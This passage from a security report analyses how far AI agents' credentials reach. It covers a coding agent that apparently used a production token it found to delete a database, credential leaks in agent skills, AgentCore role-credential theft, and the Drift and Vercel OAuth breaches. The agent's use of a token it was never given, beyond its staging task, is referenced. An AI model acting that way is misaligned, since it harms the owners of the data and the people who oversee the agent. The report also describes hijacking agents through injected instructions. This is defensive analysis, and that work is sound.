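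If PocketOS had kept its dumps in another volume on the same Railway account, the same token could have deleted them. That token could not have deleted a dump stored with a different provider, but the agent still could have if the developer's machine also held a password for that provider. The analyst therefore has to look for both credentials together. Railway's own backups are also limited, because customers can restore them only into the same project and environment.

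By luck, PocketOS still had copies of some of the lost bookings in Stripe, calendars and confirmation emails, which the Railway token couldn't access. Rebuilding a database from such records is slow. Crane expected that reconciling the Stripe records with the restored accounts would alone take weeks.

### Counting the credentials an agent can find

PocketOS had given its agent a code editor, a shell and a staging task. An inventory of these would not have shown that the agent could access production. An inventory has to include every credential the agent can find, not only those it was given.

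In the furniture shop example, the search for secrets started from *C*₀, the four credentials behind the agent's tools. For an agent with a shell on a developer's machine, *C*₀ is everything the developer's account can read on that machine, including tokens in other projects' files, environment variables, command history and the saved sessions of command-line programs. Railway's guide for agents recommends that a coding agent on a user's machine use the company's command-line program, and Railway notes that logging in saves a session on the machine. Deleting the token from Crane's file would not have removed any such session.

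An agent that has a shell and can find an account token has the token's full credential reach, even if it is also given a safer tool. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose the projects and offers a fixed set of tools. His claim that this means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because the fixed tools limit the agent's tool reach but don't remove tokens already on the disk. Running the agent in a container, an isolated environment where it sees only the files for its task, is more reliable.

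Add-ons such as agent skills make the inventory longer. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job, such as fetching a weather forecast. Many agent programs run these scripts directly on the user's machine, where they inherit access to the user's settings files and environment variables. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because the script can use any access available there without anyone granting it a particular credential.

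In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills expose credentials. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, and searched their text and code to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox containing fake credentials, three times on ordinary tasks and three times with hostile instructions in the material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

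The sample included 520 skills confirmed as affected, about 3% of the total, with 1,708 separate problems among them. Carelessness caused the problems in 437 of these skills, including 107 that had credentials written directly into their files. The other 83 were malicious. One of these offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker.

The most common problem was debug logging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. A programmer prints values to the screen to check that a script works, then forgets to remove the line. When an agent runs the script, the agent program captures the output and adds it to the model's context, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can ask for any token the script printed. An add-on can therefore expose credentials that a company has carefully kept out of the model's context. One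 skill for Google's office programs printed both an access token and a refresh token this way.

In the study, "leakage" is exposure to any recipient or channel that the skill's job doesn't require, and for most of the 520 skills that channel was the program's output. Only 68 sent credentials to an attacker's server. The 3% is therefore much higher than the share of skills that steal anything, but it is the relevant figure for an inventory of what a hijacker could get. If a developer installed 20 skills at random, the chance of at least one affected skill would be 1 − (1 − 520/17,022)²⁰, or about 46%. Developers don't choose at random, however, and popular skills may leak more or less often than average.

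The owner of an exposed credential has to revoke it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from a file doesn't remove it from copies of that file. After developers removed credentials from their skills, Chen and colleagues still found the same ones in more than 50 forks (independent copies made by other people). On Railway, deleting a token from the account's settings page revokes it immediately.

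Even that may not be enough if a thief has already used the token to create another. Railway's support bot explains in *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation* that Railway blocks OAuth tokens from creating project tokens because a project token would keep working after the user revoked the OAuth grant. But an account token can do anything its user can do through the API, so its owner should also check for tokens created after the theft.

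Moving credentials from developers' machines to a hosting company's store makes them harder for an agent to reach, but it creates a different target. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway and decrypted some of the variables that customers had stored there, where people commonly keep passwords and keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, were affected. The breach was much less dangerous for a customer whose stored keys each gave few rights to a single service than for one who had stored a key like Crane's.

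## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: the cloud role behind an agent

PocketOS's agent found a token that a person had saved in a file. On a cloud platform, an agent's code can get a credential that the platform issues automatically, without anyone saving it. In September 2026 Phantom Labs, a research team at the security company BeyondTrust, published a way to steal such credentials from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running AI agents.

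### What Phantom Labs tested

AgentCore's Code Interpreter gives an agent a sandbox for running programs. A function in AWS's software development kit installs extra Python packages there. Sergio Garcia of Phantom Labs found that an attacker who could influence a package's name could use this function to make the sandbox run a command. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that AWS fixed the flaw in April, Garcia got around the fix, and AWS fixed it again in July.

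Garcia's commands stayed inside the sandbox, but they could read temporary AWS credentials there. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for reading them: text from an attacker had to reach the function, the software kit had to be an affected version, and the Code Interpreter had to have an execution role, which is a cloud identity with its own permissions. The sandbox contained AWS credentials only if the Code Interpreter had this role, and a role with broad permissions let the attacker use other services in the customer's account.

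AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) tells customers to upgrade or to avoid passing untrusted and model-generated package names to the function. AWS did not change how credentials reach the sandbox. *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code running in an agent's environment can read the execution role's credentials, and AWS leaves customers to limit the role's permissions.

For many agents, the two fixes therefore do not change the blast radius. Code Interpreter exists to run model-written code, so someone who has completely hijacked the model can have it write code that reads the credentials. The fixes matter more for an application that lets outsiders influence only the package name.

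### How temporary credentials reach the code

A role in AWS is an identity with permissions but no password. A program that is allowed to use the role receives credentials that expire after a while. An agent's execution role is the one its code runs under, and it works much like a service account. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes how the credentials arrive:

1. The developer chooses an execution role when creating the agent, or lets a setup program create one.
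2. AgentCore runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine.
3. AgentCore obtains temporary credentials for the role and offers them at a local address inside the microVM, called the metadata service.
4. When the agent's code calls an AWS service, it fetches the credentials from that address and uses them to sign the request.

The model doesn't take part in any of this, and the tools' code doesn't need to contain a key or password. If the furniture shop's agent had tools that worked this way, an analyst filling in its credential column would find nothing in the code to write down. The role appears in the agent's cloud configuration instead.

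An agent may also be able to use more than one role. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a Code Interpreter runs under its own role, separate from the role of the agent that starts it. An agent with few permissions might therefore gain many more by running code in an interpreter whose role has broad permissions. AgentCore can also be set to let several agents share one server instance. AWS warns that any of them can then read the others' credentials, which gives each agent the combined permissions of all their roles.

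AgentCore has no setting that narrows the execution role for a particular request. AWS suggests that the agent's code obtain a second, more limited set of credentials for each task. This limits what a tool using those credentials can do, but a hijacker who can run code in the same microVM can still read the full set. BeyondTrust recommends giving Code Interpreter and AgentCore's browser no role if they don't need AWS services, but the agent itself must have one.

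### Reading a policy

A policy is the document that lists a role's permissions. Suppose the furniture shop moves its support agent to AgentCore, alongside agents for deliveries, marketing and payroll. The shop keeps 30 passwords and keys in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for them. The support agent's policy contains this statement:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
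    "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent",
    "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime",
    "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

"Action" lists what the role may do, and "Resource" lists what it may act on. The asterisk is a wildcard that matches everything. In practice, this means everything in the shop's own account, because access to another account also requires that account's permission.

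The support agent needs to remember its conversations and to read one secret, the Stripe key for refunds. It never calls the other agents. The shop can replace the statement with these two:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
    "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent"
  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:123456789012:memory/support-a1b2c3d4e5"
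},
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:us-east-1:123456789012:secret:refund-key-a1B2c3"
}
```

Each long string gives the service, the region, the account number and one named resource.

| Action | With the wildcard | With named resources |
|---|---|---|
| ListEvents | Read the stored conversations of all four agents | Read the support agent's conversations |
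| CreateEvent | Add messages to any of those conversations | Add messages to the support agent's conversations |
| InvokeAgentRuntime | Run any of the four agents and give it instructions | Not permitted |
| GetSecretValue | Read all 30 secrets | Read the refund key |

The wildcard version allows more than its four actions suggest. An attacker could instruct the payroll agent to look up salaries, or use the 30 secrets to log in to systems outside AWS. The analyst would have to include all 30 secrets in the search for further credentials.

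The narrow version still leaves two problems. It limits the role to one memory store but not to one customer, so a hijacker could read what every customer has told the support agent. The role can also read the refund key, and with that key an attacker can issue refunds above the refund tool's $200 limit.

A policy's action can also contain a wildcard. The entry `bedrock-agentcore:*` permits everything AgentCore offers, including a command that BeyondTrust singles out because it runs instructions as the administrator inside another agent's microVM. If that agent accepts callers with AWS identities, anyone with this permission can collect its credentials without prompting its model. BeyondTrust found the wildcard in BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess, one of AWS's ready-made policies.

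After expanding the wildcards, the analyst removes any permission that another policy denies, because an explicit denial in AWS overrides any permission. A company can use such a denial to forbid the dangerous command everywhere, exempting only the few people who need it.

### Which services answer the agent

A policy covers only services that check AWS permissions. The shop's stock system has no login and doesn't appear in any policy, so the analyst also has to note what a caller needs to use each service the agent can reach.

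In AgentCore, a developer can connect an agent to a company's private network so that it can use an internal database. The connection may make much else reachable. AWS advises customers to write outbound rules that allow only the traffic the agent needs. Here is how such a rule would change the result for the shop:

| Service | What it asks of a caller | Open outbound rules | Only the customer database and AWS services allowed |
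|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata service | To be inside the microVM | Gives out credentials | Gives out credentials |
| Customer database | The database password | Accepts the agent | Accepts the agent |
| Stock system | Nothing | Obeys the agent | Out of reach |
| Payroll system | An employee's login | Refuses the agent | Out of reach |
| Attacker's web server | Nothing | Receives data | Out of reach |

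The first row doesn't change because the metadata service is local to the microVM, so the request never crosses the network that the rule controls. AWS describes another local service, a platform server that manages the session and can provide a shell. An agent whose only tool makes web requests might therefore be able to get a shell by sending a request to its own microVM. AWS recommends blocking tools like this from reaching local addresses.

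Outbound rules also need testing. AWS originally advertised Code Interpreter's sandbox mode as complete isolation, but BeyondTrust (2026) found in March that data could still leave through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. AWS had closed that route by 22 April.

### Combining permissions and network routes

*Sandboxed to Compromised*, by the cloud security company Sonrai Security, shows why neither list is enough by itself. It describes an experiment in which a Code Interpreter in sandbox mode could reach Amazon's file storage but not another AWS service the researchers tried. The code could also read the role's credentials, and someone who copied them to another computer could use the role's permissions on services the sandbox couldn't reach. A network map would miss this risk because it would show only that the code had no route to those services.

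Blocking network access doesn't reliably stop credentials from leaking either, because they are a few short strings that code can include in the results Code Interpreter returns.

The analyst can combine the two lists with a short formula. Let *N* be the services that answer the agent's environment, *T* the services that trust any caller there, *P* the services that accept the agent's credentials, and *O* the services that answer the attacker's own computer. If the attacker can copy the credentials out, the reach is

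*R* = (*N* ∩ (*T* ∪ *P*)) ∪ (*O* ∩ *P*).

The first part is what the attacker can use from inside the agent's environment, including the stock system, even though it isn't listed in any permission. The second part is what the attacker can use from elsewhere, including the AWS services that Sonrai's sandbox could not reach. The payroll system is in neither part unless the attacker has an employee's login.

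The formula also shows what each kind of fix can do. An outbound rule reduces *N* but not *O*. Requiring a login on the stock system removes that system from *T*. Narrowing the role reduces *P*, and therefore both parts of the formula. A company can also add a policy condition that makes AWS refuse the credentials when they are used from outside the company's network. Like Stripe's list of approved addresses, this reduces only the second part.

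### Permissions that nobody chose

Many developers let a setup program write their agent's policy. Unit 42 examined the roles that AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore created and found wildcard permissions that covered the whole account. One agent could run all the others, read their memories, run code in every interpreter, and download any packaged application stored in the account's registry.

An attacker needed a memory store's ID to open it, but Unit 42 found the ID in a file in another agent's software, which it had downloaded. An analyst who separately considered the permission to download software and the permission to read memories might have rated the memories as fairly safe.

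Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation and said in a statement that the roles "should never be used in a production system."

In October 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack in which a person who could only chat with one public agent obtained the credentials of that agent's role. With the default permissions, that person could then reach every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored keys. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that AWS cut back the default role at some point between June and the end of September. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) adds that AWS removed the permissions that had allowed broad access to other agents, conversations and secrets.

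AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. It told the researchers that code can read its role's credentials by design, and that customers should give the role no more privileges than the agent's users have. Letting code read the credentials is reasonable because it has to sign its requests somehow, although Anthropic's proxy shows that a platform can keep at least some credentials away from code the model writes. AWS's position on the default role is weaker, because its quickest route to a working agent created a role that it told customers not to use for real work. AWS later cut the default role's permissions, which suggests that a narrower default was practical. Roles created before that change are in customers' own accounts, so a company with an older agent should check the role's permissions and not assume that AWS has narrowed them.

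Unit 42 found a similar problem when it tested an agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents. It traced the danger to the default permissions of a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its products can work on a customer's behalf. Security MEA reports that the compromised AI agent could read everything in the storage buckets of the customer's project, as well as restricted software repositories belonging to Google. A support agent with no file tool could therefore have exposed a company's stored files. An analyst who reviewed only the accounts the company had created would have missed the service agent.

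Default permissions can also help an insider. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found two parts of Vertex AI where a user with few privileges could take over a more powerful service agent. AWS's advice to match the role to its users addresses the same danger.

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported on 2 December 2026 that AWS had used its annual conference to preview separate identities for individual agents. These would make it easier to give the support agent and the payroll agent different permissions, but someone would still have to choose those permissions.

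## Drift and Context.ai: stolen OAuth grants that crossed company boundaries

An AgentCore agent's role is in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can inspect and narrow it. A company that connects an outside vendor's agent has less control, because the vendor keeps the company's tokens on its own servers, alongside those of its other customers. In 2025 and 2026, attackers broke into two such vendors and stole the tokens. In both cases they sent requests directly to the services behind the agents, without manipulating a model, so the limits in the agents' tools did not apply and only the tokens' permissions restricted what the attackers could do.

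### The Drift thefts

Drift is a chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies put it on their websites to answer visitors and find likely buyers, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the order of events as Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reconstructed it:

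1. From March to June 2025, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
3. With those tokens, the attacker copied customers' data.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the data theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Larsen, a Google analyst, said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. One of Larsen's colleagues told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

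Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected, and The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. Okta later wrote that attackers had compromised the applications of more than 700 entities, though Google had said only "potentially". Nobody has shown that the true number reached 700, but it is probably well above 22, since companies need time to investigate and many never publish the result.

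### Keys in the support records

The attacker was mainly looking for more credentials. Larsen and colleagues describe queries that counted the records in the Salesforce tables for accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. After copying the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, the data storage company.

Such a search is easy to automate because the identifier of a long-term Amazon key begins with the letters AKIA, which a program can find among millions of words. Support requests often contain these keys because a customer whose upload keeps failing may paste in the whole settings file. The analyst ran the same search for secrets on the furniture shop's shared files, but here the attacker ran it on text written by the victims' customers.

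Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published an unusually detailed record of what happened to it:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August | The attacker tried out a Cloudflare customer's token from an unknown source, but it was invalid |
| 12 August | The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce with the stolen Drift credential and listed the kinds of record there |
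| 13–14 August | The attacker studied the case records, counted accounts and users, and looked up the limits on requests |
| 17 August | The attacker copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notified its affected customers |

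Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. The attacker did not get any files attached to the cases, and Cloudflare's services were not involved.

Cloudflare used Drift so that website visitors could contact the company. That hardly requires exporting every support case, but the connection allowed it. An analyst who looked only at what the chat agent did on the website would have had no reason to consider the 104 tokens.

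Some of the stolen text also belonged to people who had never dealt with Drift. Authentic8 (2025) did not use Salesloft, but found that several of its vendors had lost data, including Authentic8's contact details. Workday (2025), which used Drift, began checking which of its vendors also used it.

### Drift's other connections

Salesloft first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August, Google corrected this, reporting that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

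These tokens had a much smaller reach than the Salesforce ones. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker could open only the accounts that had been set up to work with Drift. Elastic (2025), a software company, found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the attacker may have had read-only access to one mailbox. A few emails in it contained credentials that might still have worked. Elastic found this because it investigated even though it had not been notified.

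Some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but it had to ask these customers to revoke each key themselves in the other product's settings. A company whose inventory records only "connected to Drift" would not know from it whether it has keys to revoke.

### The company whose stolen token did not work

Okta also used Drift, and the attacker tried to access its Salesforce data with a stolen token. The attempt failed, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes this mainly to a setting that made Salesforce accept connections only from approved network addresses, which did not include the attacker's.

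This depended on Drift publishing the addresses it connected from and Salesforce offering the restriction. Both did, but Okta complains that many services offer nothing similar.

As with Stripe's list of approved addresses, an attacker can get around the restriction by working from an approved server. The attacker had been inside Drift's AWS environment, so this may have been possible, but an attacker who has to keep working from there is easier to notice and shut out.

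Another defence ties a token to the program that requested it. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program holds a private key and signs each request with it, and the service refuses the token if the signature is missing. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) recommends DPoP, and Okta sells products that support it. DPoP works against someone who steals only the token, but a vendor that stores the private key beside the token could lose both at once.

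### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, the start-up Context.ai released AI Office Suite, whose agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. People could sign up on their own and let the agents act in their other applications. An employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, did so.

Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) and a Vercel bulletin (2026) confirm most of what followed, but some details come only from other sources. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the break-in to malware that stole passwords from a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee had searched for cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock, which sells data about such infections, calls this link "highly probable", while Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls it unconfirmed.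 Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) calls the infection confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement does not mention malware.

| Step | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| Malware steals a Context.ai employee's passwords | Only Hudson Rock, from its own data |
| An intruder enters Context.ai's AWS environment in March 2026 | Context.ai |
| The intruder takes users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai, as "likely" |
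| A Vercel employee had given the tool "Allow All" permissions on a work Google account | Context.ai, as apparent; Vercel confirms that the employee used the tool |
| The attacker takes over that Google account | Vercel; Context.ai adds that a stolen token appears to have been the way in |
| The attacker gets into the employee's Vercel account | Vercel |
| The attacker moves into Vercel's internal systems and reads customers' stored settings | Vercel |
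| A customer's key turns up outside Vercel by 10 April | One customer, as Trend Micro reports |
| Somebody offers Vercel's data for sale at $2 million | The seller, as The Hacker News (2026) reports |

Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests that the employee may have signed in to Vercel through Google, that the attacker may have found passwords in mail or files, or that another connected tool may have given the attacker access. An analyst checking a similar company would have to consider all three.

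OpenAI warned a Vercel customer on 10 April that one of its keys had leaked, and the customer said the key had existed only at Vercel. Vercel disclosed the breach nine days later. The customer's report is weak evidence, but if it is right, somebody had already exposed at least one stolen key before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs.

### What the attacker could read at Vercel

Like Railway, Vercel stores settings called environment variables for its customers' programs. Some are harmless, but many are passwords or keys. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 of them, so a customer with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500.

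Vercel encrypted all variables, and customers could mark some as sensitive. Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available* explains that only a build, the process that prepares an app for release, could decrypt the sensitive ones. Vercel's systems could decrypt the others, and the attacker used this to read them. Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive variables.

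So whether a secret leaked depended on one setting, which customers had to turn on for each variable and could easily leave off. Vercel made sensitive the default the day after it disclosed the incident, and later replaced the setting with two variable types, Config and Secret. According to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, the form for adding a variable selects Secret by default, and nobody can read a Secret back after saving it.

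The protection blocks reading a variable through Vercel, but a customer's program still needs to use the value. An attacker who can release a new version of that program could make it send the value elsewhere, so Vercel told customers to look for releases they did not recognise. *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values* (Healey, 2026) describes a smaller fix from July, which blacks out sensitive values of 32 characters or more in Vercel's build logs, where a careless script might print them.

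Trend Micro first reported that the intrusion lasted 22 months and exposed the whole platform. Two days after the disclosure, it corrected the duration to about two months and the exposure to the teams whose access the attacker had obtained, and apologised for overstating the blast radius. Vercel then found a small number of further victims, and some customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not seem to have started at Vercel. It also checked the software packages it publishes, with GitHub, Microsoft and others, and found no tampering. Tampering would have spread the damage to everyone who installed the packages. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

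### Why an unused tool can keep its access

Context.ai shut down the office suite after discovering the intrusion in March. This did not cancel the tokens, because the attacker had already copied them. Context.ai says it learned of the theft only in April, from information Vercel provided.

A refresh token can also go on working after an employee has forgotten about a tool, because the vendor's software keeps using it in the background. IETF's *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body, observes that the OAuth 2.0 standard sets no rule on when refresh tokens expire. Each service therefore makes its own rules. These are the main ones for a Google account:

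| Event | Effect on a stolen refresh token |
|---|---|
| The employee stops using the tool | None |
| The vendor closes its servers | None on the thief's copy |
| The employee changes the Google password | Google cancels the token if it includes access to Gmail |
| Nobody uses the token for six months | Google may stop accepting it |
| The employee or an administrator revokes the grant | Google refuses it |

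The six-month rule helps less than it seems to. Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant*, a guide for developers, advises using each token at least every few days so that it doesn't expire from disuse. This is sensible for a calendar app that people rely on, but it also means that a tool an employee tried once in July can still have access the following March. A thief who uses the token also restarts the six months.

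Trend Micro warns that grants remain valid after a password change. This is true of many grants, but the table shows an exception for Gmail. A company can't rely on this exception, because a token that covers only files or calendars would still work.

### What administrators can do

Google Workspace administrators can decide which outside apps may ask employees for access to company data. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant broad permissions. The criticism is fair, but it comes from the company that lost the token, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss the settings.

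Blocking every unapproved app would have stopped this grant, but somebody would have to review the requests. Nudge Security (2026), which sells an agent that reviews grants, describes a manual review of a single grant. It involved checking whether the security team had vetted the app, whether the vendor had disclosed a breach in the past year, whether the employee had administrator rights, and how the scopes compared with what such apps usually need. If each review took half an hour and a company's employees had made 2,000 grants, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. The company could start with apps that can read mail or files, particularly those connected by an administrator.

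Administrators usually can't set a lifetime for every vendor's refresh tokens, but some services let them shorten sessions. Larsen and colleagues recommend setting a session timeout in Salesforce. If a service has no such setting, the company can remove grants on a schedule and let employees reconnect the tools they still need. Trend Micro suggests this kind of regular reauthorisation.

**Revocation.** According to Wiz, a Google Workspace administrator can search the list of connected apps for the vendor's name or the app's ID, find the users who granted it access, and revoke the grants. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) confirms that any request with a revoked token then fails. The administrator also has to check what the app did before its access was revoked. According to Trend Micro, many Google subscriptions keep the relevant logs for only six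 months. If an employee connected the office suite when it came out in June 2025, the record of that approval could have been gone by April 2026, although an active grant would still have appeared in the list of apps.

A vendor can revoke access much faster than its customers can. A web application generally has to present its own secret when it exchanges a refresh token, so when Salesloft replaced the secrets it managed for Drift, all the affected OAuth tokens became useless at once. Google said the Salesforce thefts stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked access on 20 August.

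Reconnecting too early can undo the benefit of revoking access. When Salesloft revoked the connections, it asked administrators to authorise Drift again. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, so administrators who reconnected promptly gave a new token to a vendor that was still dealing with the break-in. Waiting for the vendor to finish its investigation would have been safer, although there is no sign that anybody stole the new tokens, and Salesforce soon disabled the connection.

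Revoking a grant doesn't cancel other credentials the attacker used it to find. Cloudflare had to replace the 104 tokens separately. Vercel likewise warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not make the stolen keys safe.

### One vendor with many customers, one employee with many systems

The Drift attacker had many stolen tokens and repeated roughly the same steps with each, while the attacker at Vercel started from one employee's access and used it to move through one system after another.

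| | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Tokens for hundreds of customers | One employee's token, as far as Vercel has confirmed |
| How the harm grew | The same queries at each company | A new system at each step |
| What set the limit | What each customer let Drift read | What the employee's accounts led to |
| Most useful control | Narrower access and approved addresses | Consent rules, and secrets that nobody can read back |

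A thief who steals all of a vendor's tokens can access everything those tokens allow, as with the leave assistant that stored 200 employees' tokens. Repeating the attack for each customer takes little extra work. Exporting Cloudflare's cases took 202 seconds, and at that speed copying the records of 700 companies one after another would take about 39 hours. It could take longer, because other companies' databases may be larger and the attacker spent several days studying Cloudflare's first, but running one program against many companies at once could shorten it.

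A company working out its own blast radius can mostly ignore the tokens its vendor holds for other customers. Cloudflare would have lost the same support cases whether the breach affected 22 companies or 700. The number of customers does affect the likelihood of an attack, because a vendor holding tokens for 700 customers is a more attractive target than any one of them. Attackers kept targeting such vendors, and Okta reports that in October 2025 they hit Gainsight, which makes customer management software, and obtained tokens for more than 200 organisations.

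Two later cases involved vendors of AI tools. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its Console users. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on a German web host whose MCP server let customers' assistants manage their hosting accounts. The attacker read the session tokens of customers who used the server and compromised 56 of their projects.

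For an attack like the one on Vercel, the analyst needs the chaining algorithm from the furniture shop example, starting with the employee's Google token. A narrower scope for that token may not shorten the chain much, because permission to read mail can be enough to find a password or a login code. *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can't Wait* (2026), published by SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping such paths, makes this argument and calls least privilege a correct lesson but the wrong level of analysis. The article is right that nobody could have seen the danger from the Google grant alone, but "Allow All" still made the first step much easier than permission to edit a single presentation would have.

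The two kinds of harm can also combine. Each key in the support cases stolen through Drift could have started a chain, although Mandiant had seen no further use of the keys when the thefts became public. At Vercel, the chain ended in a store of many customers' secrets, which multiplied the harm again. Wiz calls it a double supply chain attack, first from Context.ai to its users and then from Vercel to its customers. Vercel believes the compromise of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

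### What an analysis beforehand could have found

A Drift customer could have worked out most of its exposure from its own settings. An analyst at Cloudflare could have listed Drift's connections, seen that one of them could read support cases, and searched the cases for keys. Cloudflare ran this search after the theft, using scanning tools its teams built in a few days. The same search a month earlier would have found many of the same tokens, and customers could have replaced them before anyone stole them. The analyst could also have noticed that Drift's token worked from any IP address.

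Listing Drift's connections would also have prevented the false reassurance of late August. An analyst who assumed the attacker had everything Drift held would have counted the mailbox connection from the start, before Google found evidence that someone had used it.

At Vercel, the starting point was harder to find because the company had never bought Context.ai's office suite, so a list of approved suppliers would not have included it. The list of connected apps in Google's administrator console should have shown it, along with the employee's name. An analyst could then have checked what that employee could open at Vercel, and whether anyone with that access could read customers' variables. If they could, that alone would have justified changing the default, whichever employee the attacker had started from.

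Customers could not have seen the intruder in Salesloft's GitHub account in the spring of 2025 or the malware on a computer at Context.ai. They also could not easily have learned that one stolen token at Salesloft would lead to all the others. Salesloft now lists annual outside audits and penetration tests in its trust centre, but customers can't tell from such a list how a vendor stores tokens or who can decrypt them. Context.ai's office suite also relied on another company, which Context.ai doesn't name, to carry out actions in users' applications, so an analyst who had examined Context.ai thoroughly might still have missed a second place where someone could steal or misuse the access.

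A customer should ask vendors about these things, but it can't verify most of the answers. It can still work out what a vendor's tokens allow, as it would for a hijacked agent, but the likelihood of a theft depends almost entirely on things the customer can't see.

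## MiniScope: working out which OAuth scopes a task needs

People who connect an agent to a work account usually accept whatever scopes its developer requested, as the Vercel employee did with "Allow All". *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that works out which scopes a task needs, asks the user for those and blocks everything else.

### How MiniScope chooses scopes

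MiniScope runs between the agent and the user's services. It starts with a list of each service's API methods, which are single operations such as listing messages, and the scopes that permit each one. It takes this list from the services' public documentation, so a hijacked agent can't alter it. The rest works as follows:

1. MiniScope groups the methods by the scopes that permit them.
2. It puts the scopes in order. If one scope permits everything another does and more, MiniScope places it higher and treats it as more sensitive.
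3. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. A scope's cost is the number of methods it permits.
4. If the user hasn't granted all of these scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the permissions behind that token and attaches the user's real credentials only to calls that pass.

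For step 3, let *x*ₛ be 1 if the solver selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

Σₛ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. This is an integer linear program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves quickly at this size.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than the task needs. Suppose one scope permits reading and labelling mail, and another permits labelling and sending. A task that labels and sends needs only the second scope, but someone who considered labelling by itself might pick the first and let the agent read mail unnecessarily. The problem is common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods have more than one route through the hierarchy.

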